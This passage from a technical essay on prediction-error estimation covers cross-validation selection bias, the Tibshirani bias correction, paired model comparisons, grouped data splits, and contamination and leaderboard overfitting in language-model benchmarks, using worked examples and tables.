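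In Varma and Simon's simulations, nested cross-validation estimated the error of shrunken centroids at 54.2%, when the true error was 50.0%. For the support vector machine, they simulated data in which ten genes really differed between the classes, and the estimate was 35.3% against a true error of 32.0%. They attribute both overestimates to fitting on 39 patients instead of 40. That cannot explain the first, because the labels in that simulation were random, so every rule is wrong half the time whatever the size of its training set. A more likely cause is the shift in class balance that distorts leave-one-out cross-validation. The average profile of the left-out patient's class comes from 19 patients instead of 20 and is slightly noisier, so fewer new patients fall close to it.

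The downward bias from selection and the upward bias from smaller training sets can offset each other. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict a chemical's activity from its structure, compared cross-validation errors from the selection step with errors on outside data. The cross-validation estimates were still too low when 40% of the data were left out, and too high when 80% were left out. The biases cancel at some proportion in between, but an analyst cannot choose it in advance because it depends on the data, the method and the number of models tried.

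Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A Bias Correction for the Minimum Error Rate in Cross-Validation*, propose a correction that needs no further fits. Let $e_k(\theta)$ be the error on fold $k$ with setting $\theta$, let $\hat\theta$ be the setting with the lowest overall error, and let $\hat\theta_k$ be the setting that happens to do best on fold $k$ alone. The estimated bias is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Bias}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\big[e_k(\hat\theta)-e_k(\hat\theta_k)\big],$$

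and the analyst adds it to the minimum error. For example, suppose there are two folds and three settings. The errors on the first fold are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25, and on the second fold 0.30, 0.15 and 0.25. The middle setting wins with an average of 0.225. On the first fold it was 0.10 worse than the best setting there, and on the second it was itself the best, so the estimated bias is 0.05 and the corrected error is 0.275.

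One dataset of healthy tissue and brain tumors had 64 training samples and 4,718 genes. The minimum cross-validation error was 4.7%, the correction added 2.7 percentage points, and the error on 64 test samples was 8%. Over 100 repetitions, the corrected estimate averaged 7.3% and the test error 7.8%. Separate simulations used 40 observations, 1,000 inputs and ten folds.

| Classifier | Signal in the data | Minimum error | Test error | Corrected error |
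|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | None | 0.384 | 0.500 | 0.511 |
| Support vector machine | None | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| Nearest neighbors | None | 0.430 | 0.500 | 0.577 |
| Shrunken centroids | Some | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.152 |
| Support vector machine | Some | 0.142 | 0.138 | 0.157 |
| Nearest neighbors | Some | 0.200 | 0.251 | 0.297 |

The correction works well for the first two classifiers on pure noise but is too large for nearest neighbors. Each fold here holds only four people, so the best setting on a single fold looks far better than it is. With five folds, the corrected error of nearest neighbors on pure noise fell to 0.524. In a second set of simulations, with 400 observations and 100 inputs, the minimum error was never more than 0.027 below the test error. Tibshirani and Tibshirani conclude that the bias is a real problem only when the inputs far outnumber the observations.

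### Comparing two models

An analyst often needs only the ranking of two models, and that can be much easier to establish than the error of either. Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, explains why for squared error. Let $\mu(x)$ be the true mean outcome at $x$. The cross-validation estimate splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{CV}_K=\frac1n\sum_i\big(y_i-\mu(x_i)\big)^2+2Z+\Delta^2.$$

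The sum is the average squared noise in the outcomes and is the same for every learner. $\Delta^2$ is the average squared distance of the fitted rules from the true mean, which distinguishes a good learner from a bad one. $Z$ averages the products of the noise and those distances, and its expectation is zero because no rule is fitted to the outcomes it predicts.

Suppose two learners with excess errors, $\Delta^2$, of 0.002 and 0.006 are evaluated on the same 10,000 observations, which have normal noise of variance 1. The noise term in each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.014, several times the difference between the learners, so we can't tell from one estimate alone which learner produced it. Subtracting one estimate from the other removes this term. If the learners' mistakes are unrelated, the remaining noise, from $Z$, has a standard deviation of about 0.0018, less than half the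 true difference of 0.004.

Wager simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 1,600 observations and ten inputs, and fitted a random forest and gradient boosting, which adds many small trees one after another. The forest was noticeably more accurate. Across the data sets, the cross-validation errors of the two methods had almost indistinguishable distributions, but they tended to be high or low on the same data sets, and the forest's error was consistently lower.

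The same logic applies when two models' mistakes are counted on the same test set. Suppose that, of 1,000 cases, one model gets 200 wrong and the other 180, and that they share 150 of these mistakes. Treating the two error rates as independent gives their difference of 2 points a standard error of 1.8 points. But only the 80 cases that exactly one model gets wrong affect the difference, and using just those gives a standard error of 0.9 points.

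Wager's theorem applies to learners whose typical prediction error shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$ but faster than $1/n^{1/4}$, and one learner must be better by a margin that does not vanish relative to their errors. The theorem does not cover two ordinary regression models that differ only in one useless extra input. The harm from the extra input and the noise in the comparison are both of order $1/n$. In large samples, leave-one-out keeps the useless input about 16% of the time, and collecting more data does not lower that rate.

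A bias that differs between models does not cancel when they are compared. Five-fold cross-validation ranked the 50-input regression below a worse one with 20 inputs because the smaller training sets raised the larger model's error more. Selection bias can also distort a comparison. In Tibshirani and Tibshirani's simulations without a signal, the minimum error was 0.384 for shrunken centroids and 0.475 for the support vector machine, a difference of 9 percentage points even though neither classifier could do better than chance. Tibshirani and Tibshirani therefore warn against comparing minimum errors across types of model without a correction.

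In a recent example, *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026) develops small language models that pick an answer from a fixed list. For every released model, the developers' own test panels overstated the score on private tests by 5.6 to 7.1 points. The panels also ranked two training recipes in the wrong order, although a nearly constant overstatement might have been harmless for choosing between models.

### Splits that leak

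Held-out data can also be compromised before anyone looks at a score, if the split puts closely related observations on both sides. Suppose that 30 people each supply 20 recordings, that a person's recordings resemble one another more than they resemble anyone else's, and that each person's diagnosis is decided by a coin flip. An analyst who shuffles the 600 recordings into ten folds and uses the one-nearest-neighbor rule will find an error close to 0, because almost every held-out recording has another recording of the same person, with the same diagnosis, in the training set. If the analyst holds out whole people instead, the expected error is 50%. The first figure is in effect an apparent error, since the rule is tested on the same 30 people whose diagnoses were in its training data.

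Baygin and colleagues advise splitting the data by whatever unit will be new when someone uses the model, whether a recording, a person, a session or a hospital.

| Structure of the data | Splitting rule |
|---|---|
| Several recordings per person, for use on new people | Keep all of a person's recordings on the same side |
| Images of both eyes of each patient | Split by patient, keeping the two eyes together |
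| Several hospitals, for use in a new one | Hold out whole hospitals |
| Groups, with one outcome rare | Keep groups whole and balance the outcomes across folds as far as possible |
| Near-duplicate images or texts | Find the copies first and keep each set of copies together |
| Records in time order, for predicting the future | Train on earlier records and test on later ones |

Baygin and colleagues warn that holding out whole hospitals gives a very uncertain estimate when there are few hospitals. If the data are split by the wrong unit, repeating the split only makes the scores more stable around the wrong value. Rescaling inputs, filling in missing values and choosing features should also use only the training part of each split. In nested cross-validation, the inner folds usually need the same grouping as the outer ones.

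When data are in time order, analysts often leave a gap between the training and test periods, at least as long as it takes for an outcome to become known. Otherwise the model trains on outcomes that nobody would have known at the time of prediction.

Near-duplicates of evaluation data in a training set are hard to find. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) audits a benchmark for measuring muscles in ultrasound images and matches 26 of its frames to tissue that also appeared in the training images of the methods under test. Similarity measures computed on whole images missed most of the matches, because the on-screen scanner text differed between copies and some copies were mirror images. Comparing only the central patch of tissue cleanly separated copies from other frames. Nine frames had no match, but the data lacked participant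 identifiers, so even those might show people from the training set.

### Models too large to refit

Developers train a large language model once, so they cannot cross-validate it. Instead, they evaluate it on a single hold-out set, a benchmark of questions or tasks. Unlike resampling, this tests the model that people will use, so there is no bias from smaller training sets. If the model had never seen the questions, and nobody had chosen it for its score on them, the only error in the score would come from the limited number of questions. An error rate of 20% on 1,000 questions would then have a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

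Developers use a popular benchmark to guide their choices for years, and they can test many versions of a model against it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested there before releasing its Llama 4 models, and the site did not require companies to publish the scores of all their versions. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores independent, the highest score would typically be about two standard deviations above the true value.

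Small gains on a public test set often disappear on a private one. The ultrasound audit also examines an entry in a public competition and estimates the noise in a score at 0.005 to 0.008, so a gain of 0.003 on the public data points in the right direction only 60% to 70% of the time. Only the entry's large design decisions held up on the private data.

The other danger is specific to models trained on much of the public internet, because the test questions may be in the training data. If a share $c$ of the questions was there, the reported accuracy is

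$$A=c\,A_{\text{seen}}+(1-c)\,A_{\text{new}}.$$

When a model has already seen some of the evaluation questions, its score combines apparent accuracy on those questions with hold-out accuracy on the rest. Suppose a model has seen 30% of the questions and answers 95% of those correctly, but only 60% of the others. It scores 70.5%, although its accuracy on new questions is 60%.

A large share of a test's questions can already be in the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search tool for very large text collections. In DCLM-baseline, a public training corpus, the tool found 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

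Finding a question in a corpus does not show that a model learned the answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested this directly by giving four publicly available base models (models that have not yet been trained to follow instructions) a few solved examples and one test question, then letting them keep writing after the answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test with the correct answers. The study counted a question as leaked only if a model reproduced its full text, options and reference answer.

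By this strict count, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and copied a spelling mistake from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong and recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | Reported average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
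| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The adjusted scores are too low, since a model could have solved some leaked questions without having seen them. On HumanEval alone, ERNIE falls from 100 to 3.66, which is surely below its real ability. But the adjustment may also miss leaks, because a model that has seen a question does not always recite it.

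*Gaperon* (2025) describes an experiment in which the developers of a French–English language model deliberately added benchmark questions to the last stage of its training. The paper reports that scores rose less than expected and that the model did not reach perfect accuracy on questions it had just trained on.

### Public questions against new ones

The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated this for mathematics. A language model turned each existing problem into a small program that produces new versions, with different numbers, names and wording, and computes their answers. The program had to reproduce the known answer to the original problem. Experts accepted all 220 of the new competition problems they checked. Sixteen models then answered the old and new problems five times each.

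| Benchmark | Original problems | New versions | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: easy, widely circulated | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 (−0.9 to +1.6) |
| Beyond-AIME: hard, little circulated | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 (−3.0 to +0.9) |
| AIME 2025: hard, circulated for a year less | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 (−9.8 to −4.3) |
| AIME 2024: hard, widely circulated | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 (−17.0 to −11.4) |

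AIME is a competition for American high-school students. All 16 models did worse on the new versions of the problems from both years, and their ranking changed. GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place on the original 2024 problems to twelfth on the new versions, so familiarity with the original problems did not affect all the models equally.

New numbers could also make a problem harder, but results on the two control benchmarks barely changed after the same process. The researchers changed the 2024 and 2025 problems by similar amounts, and the drop for 2024 was again about twice as large as for 2025 when two other language models wrote the programs. The intervals are too narrow because they reflect the variation among 16 models but treat each year's 30 problems as fixed. Another set of 30 problems might give a noticeably different drop. Cheng and colleagues also note that only the developers,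 who hold the training data, could confirm that the problems were in it. As a stronger test, they propose a time-ordered split that compares problems published before and after the models' training data end.

Programming tasks show gaps of a similar size. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, two models tried 89 software tasks, first in their original form and then with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the modified ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. The study had no control benchmark, so some of the drop may have come from the modified tasks being harder. Added difficulty may also explain some of the drop in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), in which six models lost 7.0 points on average when the researchers reworded 100 MMLU questions to refer to things indirectly. An indirect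 question can be harder to understand even for someone who has never seen the original.

Faulty tests can distort such gaps in either direction. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs from public projects. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own model and those of two competitors could recite the original fix or details of the task text for some of the bugs. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests checked for something the task description never mentioned. A model that remembers the original fix can pass such a test even though a correct solution based only on the description would fail, so the flaw magnifies the effect of exposure.

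OpenAI at first recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were also broken. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, therefore treats a passing score as evidence of ability only if the benchmark resembles the intended work, the model has not seen the solution before, and the tests reject wrong answers.

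The way people select questions can also bias the score. Cheng and colleagues modified problems from AMO-Bench, whose creators had kept only problems that strong models found difficult. The modified problems were meant to be harder, but accuracy rose from 31.8% to 44.6%. One explanation they offer is that problems picked because models failed them look harder than they are, so accuracy on new problems moves back toward the average. This is the minimum-of-many effect with questions selected instead of models, and it makes the public score too low.

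Models do not always score higher on public benchmark questions than on private ones. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of reasoning, compared the public and private halves of its questions across 47 model configurations. The two sets of scores were nearly equal, with a correlation of about 0.97. The benchmark was new, so its public questions had probably had little time to enter training data. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) compared public data sets with four newly written private ones and found significantly higher accuracy on the public data for only one model, a difference of 4.7 points (interval 0.4 to 9.1). Language models wrote those private questions, which may differ in difficulty from the public ones.

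Developers of new benchmarks now often keep most of the questions private. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) publishes 112 of its 544 prompts and keeps the other 432 private. The prompts come in families of four variants of the same question, and no family is split between the public and private sets.

### Where cross-validation survives

Researchers who work with large models still fit many small ones. A common example is a probe, a simple classifier that uses a large model's internal activity to predict something about the text, such as whether a statement is true. Fitting a probe takes seconds, so five-fold or ten-fold cross-validation takes very little time.

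A probe typically has thousands of inputs and perhaps a few hundred labeled texts, conditions under which Tibshirani and Tibshirani found sizable selection bias. Researchers often fit a probe to every layer of the large model and report the best layer. With 60 layers, the reported score is the best of 60 noisy scores, so the layer should be chosen using only the training data in each outer fold. Texts written from the same template or about the same subject need to stay in one fold because they are effectively near-duplicates. Cross-validation also holds texts out of the probe's training only, not the large model's. If the large model was trained on those texts, its internal activity on them may differ from its activity on new texts, and no split of the probe's data would reveal the difference.
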